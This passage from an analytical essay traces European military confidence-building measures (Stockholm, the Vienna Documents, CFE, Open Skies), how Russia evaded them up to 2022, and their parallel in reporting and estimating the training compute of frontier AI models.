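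The main obstacle was inspection, which the Soviet Union had for decades regarded as espionage. At the end of August 1986 it sent the chief of its general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, to tell the conference that it would accept inspection on Soviet territory. He gave the speech in civilian clothes and then changed into uniform to answer journalists' questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*. The conference adopted its agreement three weeks later. The agreement gave foreigners their first automatic right to inspect conventional forces deep inside Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*.

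The *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (U.S. Department of State, 1986) required states, from January 1987, to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, if they were organised as a division or as at least two brigades or regiments. For amphibious landings and parachute drops the threshold was 3,000 troops. The rules now applied to the whole of Europe, including Soviet territory as far as the Urals. A notification had to include map coordinates, the dates and purpose of each phase, and the numbers of tanks, artillery pieces and helicopters.

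When a military activity involved at least 17,000 troops, the host had to invite observers from every other participating state, each of which could send two. The host had to brief them daily, show them the main combat units and, where possible, let them talk to commanders and soldiers. These requirements addressed most of the complaints from the 1970s, but the host still wrote the programme and guided the observers around. It could also examine their binoculars before allowing their use and keep observers away from restricted sites.

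Every November, states also had to exchange a calendar of the notifiable exercises they planned for the following year. They could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it was in the calendar, or one of more than 75,000 unless they had announced it a year earlier still. The State Department's summary describes these periods as one year and two years. In fact, since the deadline was 15 November, a state could list an exercise of 50,000 troops less than seven weeks before it began on 1 January, or more than a year before one in December. Even so, anyone who wanted to use a very large exercise as cover for an attack had to plan it well ahead or openly break the rule. (Smaller exercises called without warning to the troops were exempt from the 42 days.)

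Any state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and demand to inspect it. The other state had to agree within 24 hours and let the inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. It could dispute the reasons for the request, but the dispute could not delay the inspection. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both, using their own cameras, maps and binoculars. Their report went to all 35 states.

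The inspected state also had some protection. It could close off sensitive installations and keep inspectors out of its ships, aircraft and military vehicles, although it was not supposed to use these restrictions to hide an exercise. It didn't have to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. Three 48-hour inspections amounted to six days a year, in an area that might be as large as the European part of the Soviet Union.

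States began using these rights immediately. Ian Stewart, a British defence minister, told Parliament in April 1988 that eight Warsaw Pact exercises and nine NATO ones had been large enough to require observers in 1987 (Hansard, 1988), a total of seventeen. Under the Helsinki rules, observers had attended an average of about six exercises a year, large and small combined.

Stewart also listed the first nine inspections. The Soviet Union had inspected three NATO exercises and East Germany one, while the United States had inspected three Warsaw Pact exercises and Britain two. None found evidence of a violation. In October 1989 another minister, Archie Hamilton, told Parliament that in Britain's experience Warsaw Pact exercises had complied with the agreement (Hansard, 1989).

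This evidence is good but limited. Britain had no obvious reason to flatter the Warsaw Pact, and its own people had gone to look. But nine inspections over sixteen months could cover only a small part of Europe. East–West relations were also improving quickly, so states had less to hide than five years earlier. The record shows that the procedures worked between governments that increasingly wanted them to, which is an easier test than a crisis.

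### Vienna: the armies themselves

The Stockholm rules covered what armies did in the field and revealed little about forces in their barracks. The CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990) filled this gap by requiring each state to declare its land and air forces to all the others every December. (The CSCE, the conference that had produced the Helsinki and Stockholm agreements, later became the OSCE.) For each land brigade or regiment, the state gave the peacetime location, the authorised number of personnel, and the numbers of tanks, artillery pieces and other major weapons. It also had to report its military budget and its plans for deploying major new weapons.

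Under the Vienna Documents, states may check such a declaration through an evaluation visit, in which a small team compares a declared unit with the data. Each state must accept between one and fifteen visits a year, depending on how many units it has, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023).

The 1990 version also created a procedure for unusual military activity. If a state's forces carry out significant, unscheduled activity away from their normal bases, any worried state can ask for an explanation, and the other state must reply within 48 hours. If the reply isn't reassuring, the requesting state can call a meeting with the other state alone or with all participants, which must take place within another 48 hours. The procedure has no troop threshold, so a state can use it even when nobody has broken a rule.

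States revised the document several times. The 1990 version kept the Stockholm threshold of 13,000 troops for notification. By 2011 the thresholds had fallen to 9,000 troops for notification and 13,000 for observation. Alternative thresholds for tanks, armored vehicles and artillery prevented states from avoiding their duties by fielding a lot of equipment with few soldiers. The latest revision took effect on 1 December 2011, after an 11-year deadlock over modernising the rules, according to the OSCE article *Vienna Document 2011*.

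| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, as of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises that need notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Observers | Optional | Required from 17,000 troops | Required from 13,000 troops |
| Soviet (later Russian) territory covered | 250 km from the frontier | To the Urals | To the Urals |
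| Annual calendar of exercises | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inspections a state must accept | None | Up to three a year | Up to three a year |
| Annual data on forces | No | No | Yes, with evaluation visits |

### One exercise under the 2011 rules

Suppose a country planned an exercise with 14,000 troops for 3 to 14 June 2013. The Helsinki rules would not have required it to notify anyone. The Stockholm rules would have required it to give notice but not to invite observers, and the 2011 rules required both. Most of the steps below date from Stockholm.

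By 15 November 2012 the country entered the exercise in its calendar, listing its purpose, area, approximate size and the two-week period in which it would begin. By 22 April 2013, 42 days before the start, the country sent a detailed notification to the other 56 participating states. It also invited them to send observers and gave them three weeks to reply. Each state could send two, for a maximum of 112, though exercises usually drew far fewer.

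On 3 June there were 10,000 troops in the field, too few to require observation. The number reached 14,000 on 5 June, so the host had to have the observers in place by then. It briefed them on the plan and any changes since the notification, gave them maps, and drove them out each day to see the main units. The observers could compare the number of tanks they saw with the number in the notification. On 12 June units began to go home, the total fell below 13,000, and the host's duty ended. The observers left the next day.

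A neighbor with doubts had other ways to check besides this tour. If its satellites had shown a second force gathering 80 km away on 7 June, it could have demanded an inspection of that area the same day and had inspectors in the country by the evening of 8 June. If 5,000 troops had still been in the field on 18 June, four days after the exercise was supposed to end, it could have used the procedure for unusual activity to ask why. The reply would have been due by 20 June, and a meeting could have followed by 22 June.

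The host exceeded the observation threshold by only 1,000 troops. If it had used 1,100 fewer, it would still have had to give notice, but no observers would have come.

### Why a demanded inspection is stronger evidence than an invited visit

Observers see an activity that the host has announced, on a programme that the host has written. Their visits are useful for calming fears about an innocent exercise. It is also hard to stage an entire exercise of 14,000 troops for visitors, and an observer who counts twice as many tanks as the notification listed has found an important discrepancy. But a state can cooperate fully with observers while hiding a second force elsewhere, so a good visit is almost no evidence about places they didn't see.

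Inspectors choose the site and arrive within a day and a half. In that time a state could hide some equipment or invent a cover story, but it probably could not send a division home unnoticed, so cheating carries a real risk of exposure.

A hypothetical example shows how much more an outsider might learn from an inspection than from an invited visit. Suppose the outsider thinks a state is equally likely to be complying or hiding an unannounced exercise. A complying state would certainly pass either check. A cheating state would pass an invited visit to its announced exercise 95% of the time, so a good visit would raise confidence that the state is complying only from 50% to 51%. If inspectors guided by a satellite photograph would find the hidden force 60% of the time, finding nothing would raise confidence from 50% to 71%.

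Much of that advantage comes from knowing where to look. If the inspectors had no photograph and picked an area more or less at random, they might find the hidden force 5% of the time, and a clean inspection would be no better evidence than the guided tour. A state had to accept only three inspections a year, so one that hid things well could expect to pass them all. States therefore had to combine inspections with their own means of watching from outside, whose role the Stockholm agreement expressly recognised.

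The duty to accept inspection also made a refusal much stronger evidence against a state. Before 1987, a state that didn't invite observers might have been planning something or might have been secretive, and it had broken no promise either way. Afterwards, a state that turned away a valid inspection request was in breach whatever its reasons. Honest states could accept this rule and had little reason to refuse an inspection, because inspectors had to stay out of the most sensitive sites.

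States also inspected each other routinely, without serious suspicion. In August 2020, Russian and American officers took part in a three-day inspection in northern Germany, which the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *DTRA resumes Arms Control activities in Europe* (2020) describes as the first in Europe since the start of the Covid pandemic. A routine inspection is less likely to find a violation than one based on a tip, but it keeps the procedure in use and lets a state send inspectors without making an accusation.

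### Limits on weapons and flights overhead

None of these measures limited how many weapons a state could own, so a state could comply with all of them while building an army large enough to overrun its neighbors. To address this, NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990. It capped each side's tanks, artillery, armored combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. With fewer of these weapons, a surprise attack would be harder to mount even if nobody detected the preparations.

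The *CFE Treaty* (1990) defines a battle tank by features that an inspector can check, so that everyone counts the same things. A tracked armored fighting vehicle counts if it weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a gun of at least 75 mm that can rotate 360 degrees. Inspectors visited declared sites to check whether the numbers were right. Russia announced its first inspection of American forces in Germany on 10 August 1992, and its team landed in Frankfurt three days later, according to FAS's *First U.S. Escort Mission*. By then American inspectors had carried out nine inspections in the East.

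The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, revived an idea President Eisenhower proposed in 1955. Its members may fly unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras and other sensors over each other's territory. The pictures are most useful to countries without spy satellites, and because both sides can have copies, a government can discuss them openly without revealing what its own intelligence services can see. Von Arx (2012), in *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, describes the two treaties and the Vienna Document as complementary. For example, if a flight photographed tanks at a base where the annual data listed none, another state could use the Vienna rules to ask for an explanation or demand an inspection. But the host knows when the aircraft is coming and can move or cover some of what it doesn't want photographed.

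## How European states evaded the rules, and what evasion revealed

European governments seldom broke these rules openly. More often they circumvented them, keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Some withdrew instead, as treaties generally allow. Several of the best-known cases are hard to classify as breach or circumvention, because that depends on who commanded which troops, and often only the state running the exercise knew.

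### Incomplete notices and convenient labels

On 14 August 1981 the Soviet Union told the other signatories of the Helsinki Final Act that it would hold manoeuvres in the Baltic Sea and in its Baltic and Byelorussian military districts. The exercise, Zapad-81, began on 4 September, exactly 21 days later, so the notice came in time. But it gave neither the number of troops nor the types of unit, according to NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981), and Western diplomats who asked the ministries in Moscow learned nothing more. The Final Act required both details, so the Soviet Union had breached it, though it was a political commitment rather than a treaty.

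The exercise took place next to Poland, where the Solidarity trade union was challenging communist rule, and NATO believed that the Soviet Union was implicitly threatening force there. A government that wants to frighten a neighbor may prefer to announce an exercise without disclosing its size.

The United States took more than two years to make a formal complaint. In January 1984 a fact sheet published by the Reagan Library (1984) listed the notification of military exercises among seven "matters of serious concern". A year later Reagan's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* reaffirmed that the Soviet Union had violated the Final Act. By then the Warsaw Pact had also stopped inviting NATO observers to its major manoeuvres. A British minister told Parliament that the last invitation had come in 1979 (Hansard (1984)). Ending the invitations did not breach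 or circumvent the Final Act, which let the host decide whether to invite observers.

American officials had also looked for a way around the same rules. In declassified cables from 1976, described by Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive in Washington, State and Defense Department advisers proposed calling the annual Reforger exercise a "movement" instead of a "maneuver", because notice of movements was optional. Unredacted suggests that the United States may therefore have given no notice of its large autumn exercises in 1983, which alarmed Moscow, but this is an inference from the 1976 cables.

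Before signing the CFE Treaty, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armored vehicles beyond the Urals, where the treaty's limits didn't apply. The treaty did not yet bind anyone, so this was circumvention at most. The Soviet Union then declared that several army divisions now belonged to the navy, as coastal defence or naval infantry, and that their weapons didn't count. The other signatories considered this a breach, because a tank on land should count whichever service owns it. They held up ratification until Moscow agreed, in June 1991, to count the weapons. According to *From crisis to strategy* (Graef, 2025), Russia has drawn on equipment from beyond the Urals on a massive scale in the present war.

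### Exercises just below the threshold

NATO (2017) lists the troop numbers Russia's defence ministry announced for its main annual exercises from 2008 to 2017. All six exercises in the western and southern military districts had an announced size of between 8,000 and 12,700 troops, below the 13,000 at which a host must invite observers. In the central and eastern districts, which NATO treats as outside the area the rules cover, three of the four had more than 13,000, including 100,000 in 2014 and 95,000 in 2015. An army has no obvious reason to need so many more troops to practise in Siberia than opposite NATO.

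Russian general Yuri Netkachev told a newspaper that the figure of 8,000 troops for Kavkaz 2008, an exercise near Georgia, was "officially underestimated" to avoid inviting foreign observers. The exercise ended on 2 August 2008, but troops remained at the border. Within days, Russia was fighting in Georgia with a force that NATO puts at about 40,000.

The Zapad exercises, held every four years, attracted the most attention. Estimates for 2017 differ widely, and the highest comes from Estonia. *Zapad 2017 vs Zapad 2021*, by the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, compares the last two exercises in the table.

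| Exercise | Announced beforehand | Other figures for the total | Who gave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapad 2009 | 11,900 | 13,000 | NATO |
| Zapad 2013 | 11,920 | 90,000 | NATO |
| Zapad 2017 | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 | NATO, citing foreign analysts |
| | | About 100,000 | Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service |
| Zapad 2021 | 12,800 in Belarus alone; about 200,000 in all | About 200,000 | Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service |

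The gap of only 1,100 in the 2009 figures may understate the evasion. *Zapad-2017* (2017), from the British defence institute RUSI, describes Zapad 2009 as one of three parts of a larger autumn exercise, which Russia declared as three separate exercises. An estimate for Zapad alone would miss the other two.

The figure of 100,000 for 2017 deserves some suspicion. DW's *What are Russia's Zapad war games?* (2017) reported before the exercise that Estonia expected about that many, and the Estonian service gave the same number afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned that the size of Zapad 2017 might become a persistent myth. Counts made after an exercise can be just as unreliable. For Kavkaz 2016, which Russia had announced at 12,500, NATO gives 120,000, while RUSI reports that Russia later admitted to 222,000. Watson (2020), in *Strengthening Conventional Arms Control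 in Europe*, quotes the Russian news agency TASS as counting "more than 120,000" people, some of them civilians. All of these estimates are far above 13,000, so the uncertainty doesn't make the announced figure credible, but an outsider should treat any particular total as tentative.

Whether Zapad 2017 was a breach is less clear than the total troop numbers suggest. Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* reports that Belarus formally notified the OSCE of 12,700 troops, 10,200 in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia. NATO's article puts the number actually in Belarus at about 12,000. Even on NATO's figures, Belarus stayed below the observation threshold on its own soil and had given the required notice. The other 48,000 to 58,000 troops were in Russia, which gave no notice because it claimed to have only a couple of thousand exercising there.

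The thresholds apply to troops under a single operational command, so Russia had found a loophole if its troops took part in several unconnected exercises, but had committed a breach and disguised it as a loophole if one headquarters ran them all. NATO's spokesperson argued that the activities "constituted a single strategic exercise". General Salyukov, who commanded the Russian army, came close to agreeing when he told TASS afterwards that Russia had displayed only part of the exercise, which had used many training ranges. Russia invited military attachés to a closely managed visitors' day near St Petersburg and presented this as equivalent to observation.

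In 2021 Russia stopped pretending that its exercise was small. A Belarusian general had announced 12,800 troops for Belarus, but Rochan Consulting's *Zapad-2021 Strategic-Operational exercise* (2021) reports that a Russian general then gave about 200,000 for the whole exercise. ICDS (2021), an Estonian think tank, suspected that this figure was exaggerated. The ministry's equipment figures lend this some support, since slightly more than 290 tanks is very few for 200,000 people. It is also just short of the 300 tanks that would have required observers. The exact total hardly matters, because Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, said that 20,000 troops had taken part at a single training area, Mulino, on 13 September. NATO said that Russia and Belarus had not invited it to send observers, according to The Moscow Times (2021), so on Russia's own figures this looks like a clear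 breach.

An article in War on the Rocks cites NATO officials who said that Russia had declared every exercise since 1991 to be below 13,000 troops. This pattern is good evidence that Russia wanted to avoid observers, but it makes any single evasion a poor predictor of war. Russia understated the size of its Kavkaz 2008 exercise and went to war in Georgia within days. It also understated exercises in 2009, 2016 and 2017, and no invasion directly followed those.

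### Snap exercises and restricted flights

A state that holds a snap exercise, one its own troops aren't warned about, has to notify other states only when the exercise starts, and it needn't invite observers if the exercise lasts less than 72 hours. Anthony's *Confidence- and security-building measures in Europe*, a chapter from the Swedish peace institute SIPRI, counts six large Russian snap exercises in 2013 and lists five more in 2014. Gerasimov put the total at 24 by November 2017, and NATO reports that some involved around 150,000 troops.

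Russia said it was testing reforms begun after the Georgian war, which were meant to produce a smaller army that could react faster. This is plausible, and telling other countries weeks ahead would have spoiled the surprise. Such exercises were lawful under the Vienna rules, and even holding them often was at worst circumvention. But the exercise of February 2014, held under the exemption for testing readiness, seems to have also helped hide the start of an invasion. According to Anthony, it moved forces into position for the operation in Crimea and served as a smokescreen for sending in special forces and airborne troops.

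Under Open Skies, the argument was over distances. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 km, complaining that a Polish flight in 2014 had disrupted air traffic there. Watson finds no provision in the treaty that permits such a limit, so it was a breach, though a small one, and Russia gave a reason for it. In February 2020 Russia relaxed the limit for an American, Estonian and Lithuanian flight. Russia also kept flights 10 km away from Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions that broke away from Georgia. The treaty requires that distance from the borders of non-members, and Russia regards the regions as independent states. Georgia does not, and it had barred Russian flights over its own territory since 2012.

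Neither restriction hid much of Russia, but both helped to undermine the Open Skies Treaty. The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave, and Russia left in 2021. Both withdrawals were lawful. Russia took longer to leave the CFE Treaty. It suspended its participation in December 2007, which was legally doubtful because the treaty provides for withdrawal but not suspension, and formally withdrew in 2023. NATO members then suspended their own participation, and Belarus did the same in May 2024.

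When a state withdraws from an agreement, it announces that it no longer accepts the obligation, so others can plan accordingly. A state that stays in and quietly cheats continues to collect information from everyone else without giving that warning.

### Crimea, 2014

The Vienna rules had their hardest test so far in the weeks after the February snap exercise. *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019), a study for the PIR Center in Moscow, reports that in early March, before Crimea's referendum on joining Russia, Ukraine invited military representatives of other OSCE states to visit. This was the first use of a provision that lets a state host visitors to dispel concerns about military activity. The representatives tried several times to enter Crimea, but unidentified armed men stopped them each time.

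The visitors therefore saw nothing of the forces inside. But they established that armed men controlled the way into Crimea and didn't want foreign officers there. Because the men wore no identification, no state had formally refused anything, and the rules didn't cover a refusal that no state acknowledged.

States also sent requests to Russia and Ukraine under the procedure for unusual military activity. By the end of October 2014, 27 states had carried out 19 verification activities in Ukraine, and 11 states, including Ukraine, had carried out five in Russia. Ukraine had good reason to want visitors and could accept as many as it liked, while Russia could stop at its quota. Watson points out that three inspections a year are too few in a crisis and that the rules don't provide for follow-up inspections outside the quota.

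### From the first build-up to the invasion

In spring 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine but did not invade. Ukraine asked for an explanation under the same procedure, and Russia refused, insisting that it had no obligation to give one. Russia did accept a Swiss inspection in Voronezh and Belgorod, two regions near the border (Rosa-Hernández, 2023, *How Russia’s retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security*).

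Russia also assured other states that the troops and equipment for Zapad 2021 would go home after the exercise. Ukraine later told the OSCE that most of the equipment had stayed where it was.

In January 2022 Russia and Belarus announced a joint exercise in Belarus, Union Resolve. Latvia asked for an inspection to find out whether the exercise was large enough to require notice, and was refused on the grounds of Covid-19. (Rosa-Hernández attributes the refusal to Russia, while the American delegation to the OSCE attributed one to Belarus.) Russia then stopped hosting inspections and evaluation visits altogether, citing the same reason. The excuse was weak. Russian officers had taken part in an inspection in Germany in August 2020, well into the pandemic, and an exercise with thousands of soldiers carried a greater risk of infection than a visit by four inspectors.

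Two requests for explanations followed in February, one to Belarus and one to Russia.

| February 2022 | Baltic states' request to Belarus | Ukraine's request to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Lithuania asks, also for Latvia and Estonia | |
| 11 | Belarus replies | Ukraine asks; Russia has 48 hours |
| 13 | | Ukraine reports no reply and requests a meeting |
| 14 | Belarus attends a meeting and answers few questions | Russia sends a note denying any significant activity |
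| 15 | | Russia refuses to attend the consultations |
| 16 | All states meet; Belarus attends, Russia doesn't | |
| 18 | | All states meet without Russia and adopt nothing |

The Baltic states asked for little, according to the record of the 16 February meeting, OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022). They asked how many troops were taking part, with which major weapons, and when the Russian units would go home. They also asked how open Belarus would be about the exercise and whether it would host a visit. Any army running an exercise knows its own troop numbers, and Latvia's delegate found it "extremely hard to believe" that Belarus did not know them.

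Belarus maintained that Union Resolve was below the thresholds. But one of its generals had said in January that almost all the Belarusian armed forces would take part, along with Russian units from the Far East. The United States estimated that Russia had moved roughly 30,000 troops into Belarus and had well over 150,000 along Ukraine's borders. Belarus also admitted that some Russian units were carrying out tasks outside the exercise, and the American delegation asked why they were reinforcing the border with Ukraine.

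Belarus did invite Lithuania and Latvia to observe the last three days. Lithuania welcomed the invitation but replied that voluntary openness could not replace what the rules required.

Ukraine asked Russia for similar information. Its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, requested the purpose, location and end date of the activity and details of the units and equipment, according to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*. Defense News' *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements* (2022) correctly described a substantive answer as unlikely. On 13 February Kuleba announced that Russia had failed to respond, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up*. Suspilne, the Ukrainian public broadcaster, reported that a letter did arrive but that Ukraine's foreign ministry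 rejected it as late and empty.

Russia's foreign ministry disputed this account in a statement reproduced in Embassy Life's *Response of the official representative of the Russian Foreign Ministry*. It said that Russia had answered, that it was doing nothing "unusual" near Ukraine, and that the procedure therefore didn't apply. It also accused Ukraine of massing its own forces and shelling civilians in the Donbas. Konstantin Gavrilov, who led the Russian delegation in Vienna, told TASS that the troop movements were planned training that required no notice. Russia did not attend the meeting on 18 February, recorded in OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), and Gavrilov told TASS afterwards that the meeting had adopted no resolutions. Russia invaded six days after the meeting, partly from Belarus.

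Russia breached the procedure by replying late and not attending the consultations. It also claimed that nothing unusual was happening. If other states had accepted that claim, the procedure would have become useless, because any state could avoid questions by declaring its own conduct normal. Belarus is harder to classify because it replied, attended and invited guests, but still withheld the facts that mattered.

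### Russia's objections

Russia had complaints of its own, some of them reasonable. Moscow refused to update the Vienna Document, most visibly at a special meeting in November 2016. According to Shakirov, it wanted new rules on exercises only as part of a wider settlement, in which NATO would stop treating Russia as a threat to deter and the two sides would agree on new limits for conventional forces. Moscow thought that updating the document alone would falsely suggest that cooperation was continuing as normal. NATO openly wanted the update in order to see more of what Russia was doing, so Russia could expect to give up more than it got.

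The rules also concentrate on land forces. Russia proposed extending them to navies in the late 1990s. Western governments themselves showed little interest in revising the rules during the 2000s, and some refused to discuss related proposals after Russia suspended the CFE Treaty. Any state can also use the loophole for divided exercises. Graef notes that multinational exercises often stay below the thresholds, sometimes deliberately, because each part takes place in a different country.

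In March 2023 Gavrilov complained that Russia had learned from the press about Orion 23, a large multinational exercise in France. Russia had also accused 29 states of sending some of their notices late. These lapses, if they happened, deserved correction, but they don't explain why Russia withheld its own troop numbers in February 2022.

In 2019, Shakirov proposed a remedy that would have required little of Moscow and no rule changes. Russia could hold one large exercise under full observation, ideally in return for a Western gesture. Zapad 2021 would have been an obvious occasion.

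### After the invasion

Russia never formally renounced the Vienna Document. In August 2022 its defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said the document was still in force but had no prospects in practice, because inspections without trust amounted to intelligence gathering. On 6 March 2023 Russia confirmed that it would not provide that year's data on its forces. Russia was in breach because it stopped carrying out its duties while remaining a participant.

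Other states have also reduced their participation. Ukraine, which is fighting a war on its own territory, no longer takes part in the annual exchange of data. EU and NATO members and like-minded states have a policy of "no business as usual" that excludes inspections in Russia and Belarus. Graef wrote in March 2025 that no state had used the procedure for unusual military activity since March 2022.

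Belarus has kept up more of the routine. Before Zapad 2025 (12 to 16 September), a Belarusian general announced that his country had notified all participating states and invited observers, according to the European Leadership Network's *Not so quiet on the Western Front* (2025), a commentary also by Graef. Lithuanian intelligence expected no more than 30,000 troops in total, 8,000 of them in Belarus. Belarus claimed to have cut its part of the exercise by almost half, from a planned 13,000 troops, and to have moved some of it away from NATO's borders. If these figures were right, Belarus was not required to invite observers.

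That makes the invitation more informative than one the rules require, but only about Belarus. The war in Ukraine had tied up much of Russia's army, so a smaller exercise was no sacrifice, and Belarusian officials offered reassurances while also talking about planning the use of nuclear weapons. Observers in Belarus also couldn't see the larger part of the exercise, which took place in Russia. Still, Belarus had remained in Open Skies, continued to request inspections in NATO countries, and proposed mutual inspections with its neighbors within 80 km of its borders. It seems to want some contact with the West that Russia doesn't, though it had also aided the invasion of Ukraine three years earlier.

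### Failure or warning?

Many people regard this history as a simple failure. Anthony saw weakness in Europe's cooperative approach to security as early as 2014. The Swedish analyst Johan Engvall, whom Shakirov quotes, called the Vienna Document a "fair-weather" tool, too weak for a severe crisis. The Belarusian Foreign Ministry, on the other side, similarly argued that the procedure for unusual activity had produced no results in 2008, 2017 or 2021.

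The measures mostly don't restrict what an army may do, so their failure to stop Russia in 2008, 2014 or 2022 is a weak criticism of them. A more serious one is that they gave other states little reliable information when it mattered most. Russia could use up its quota of inspections, call an exercise a snap check, or stay away from a meeting.

The opposite view is that the measures worked as a warning, because a state with nothing to hide would have answered. Rosa-Hernández argues that the measures made it easier for Ukraine and NATO countries to publicly call out the build-up and put their suspicions on record. Before the invasion, on 16 February, Latvia told the OSCE that Belarus and Russia must have "something to hide" if they gave no concrete answers.

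How much an observer can learn from a refusal depends on which explanations the observer is trying to tell apart. Suppose, for illustration, that a state holding a routine exercise would refuse to explain it 20% of the time, a state bluffing to extract concessions 80%, and a state about to invade 90%. After a refusal, an observer who had thought routine training and a bluff equally likely would be 80% confident that it was a bluff, but one who had thought a bluff and an invasion equally likely would be only 53% confident of an invasion. In February 2022 few governments still believed Russia was conducting routine training. They disagreed about whether it would attack, and its refusal to answer, which repeated a refusal from the previous spring, was weak evidence on that question.

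The refusal to admit inspectors was probably more informative, because it was a change. In spring 2021 Russia had let Swiss inspectors into two border regions, and in January 2022 it closed the whole country to them. A state planning to invade has more reason to hide where its tanks are going than one that is bluffing, which often wants them seen. The refusal was still only one sign among many, and it was more useful to governments without satellites, because those with satellites already had better evidence.

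Graef's position falls between the two. He argues that the measures can build confidence in peaceful intentions only if governments treat non-compliance "as a signal of political intent that has clear consequences", which they often didn't do. In the years of better relations, he writes, inspections came to rely on faith in the other state, when they should have tested whether that faith was justified. He also blames poor links between arms control and intelligence officials, which meant that the same person might never see both a missing notice and a satellite image.

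The CFE dispute of 1991 supports him. The other signatories objected at once, withheld something Moscow wanted, and got the weapons counted within months. But the Soviet Union wanted the treaty, and no penalty available under the Vienna rules would probably have changed Russia's mind in 2022. Consequences would have done more good earlier, when Russia still cared enough about appearing to comply to announce 12,700 troops instead of 13,000.

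Graef's condition also needs a way to separate bad faith from administrative failure. If Russia's count is right, 29 governments sent notices late, and almost none of them were planning a war. If a government corrects a late notice when asked, the delay was probably a clerical failure. Russia could have broken its silence at three meetings over four days in February 2022, but it attended none of them.

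## Reporting computing power

European states declared troops and tanks because an attack needs both. The nearest equivalent in AI is compute, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The chips are expensive, come from a handful of manufacturers and use a lot of electricity, so a large collection of them is hard to overlook. But it is harder to interpret than a division of tanks, because the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model one week and to answer customers' questions the next, with no change visible from outside the building.

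A full report would list how many chips a party holds, where they are, how many operations each training run used, and what the party did with its chips and models after training. Lawmakers have concentrated on operations per training run, but that figure omits much, including compute used after training. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows that a finished model can solve harder tasks when its user lets it use more compute. Two models trained with the same number of operations can therefore differ widely in what they can do.

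### Who has to report now

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest duty to report computing power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model poses no such risk, but it still has to notify the Commission. It must also record the compute, training time and energy used, and provide the record on request.

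California set its threshold ten times higher, with SB 53 defining a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. The law doesn't require developers to report the total. Each developer calculates its own total and decides whether the law applies to it. Crossing the threshold triggers other duties, including one, described in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws.

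The United States briefly had a broader federal rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Anyone with a computing cluster theoretically capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the estimate below, also had to report its location and total capacity. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. It never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export regulation that also used the 10^26 threshold, appeared that same month, and the Commerce Department abandoned it in May.

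The lapsed order was the only one of these rules aimed at both whoever trains the model and whoever holds the chips, which are often different companies. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If only the well-known developers report, most of the world's AI chips will go unreported.

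### Estimating a training run from outside

To estimate the compute in a training run, multiply four numbers:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. Suppose a developer uses 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days:

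20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25

This run uses six times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but stays well under California's threshold of 10^26. It crosses the EU's threshold on its fifteenth day and would have to run about 55 days longer to reach California's. The lapsed federal order would not have required the developer to report the run or the cluster.

Someone outside the company would have to work from evidence of very uneven quality.

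| Input | Value | What outsiders can check | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 | Sales and shipping records, the size of the site, its power supply | Whether the developer has resold some or rents others elsewhere |
| Speed per chip | 10^15 a second | The manufacturer's specifications | Which number format the run used |
| Utilisation | 40% | A rough range, from power use and from similar runs | The actual rate |
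| Duration | 90 days | How long the site drew heavy power | When this run began and ended |
| Share of chips on this run | All of them | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a site with 20,000 chips needs roughly 28 megawatts. A utility would know about a load like that, and a satellite could photograph the substation and the cooling units. But a busy chip draws much the same power whether it is training a new model or running an old one.

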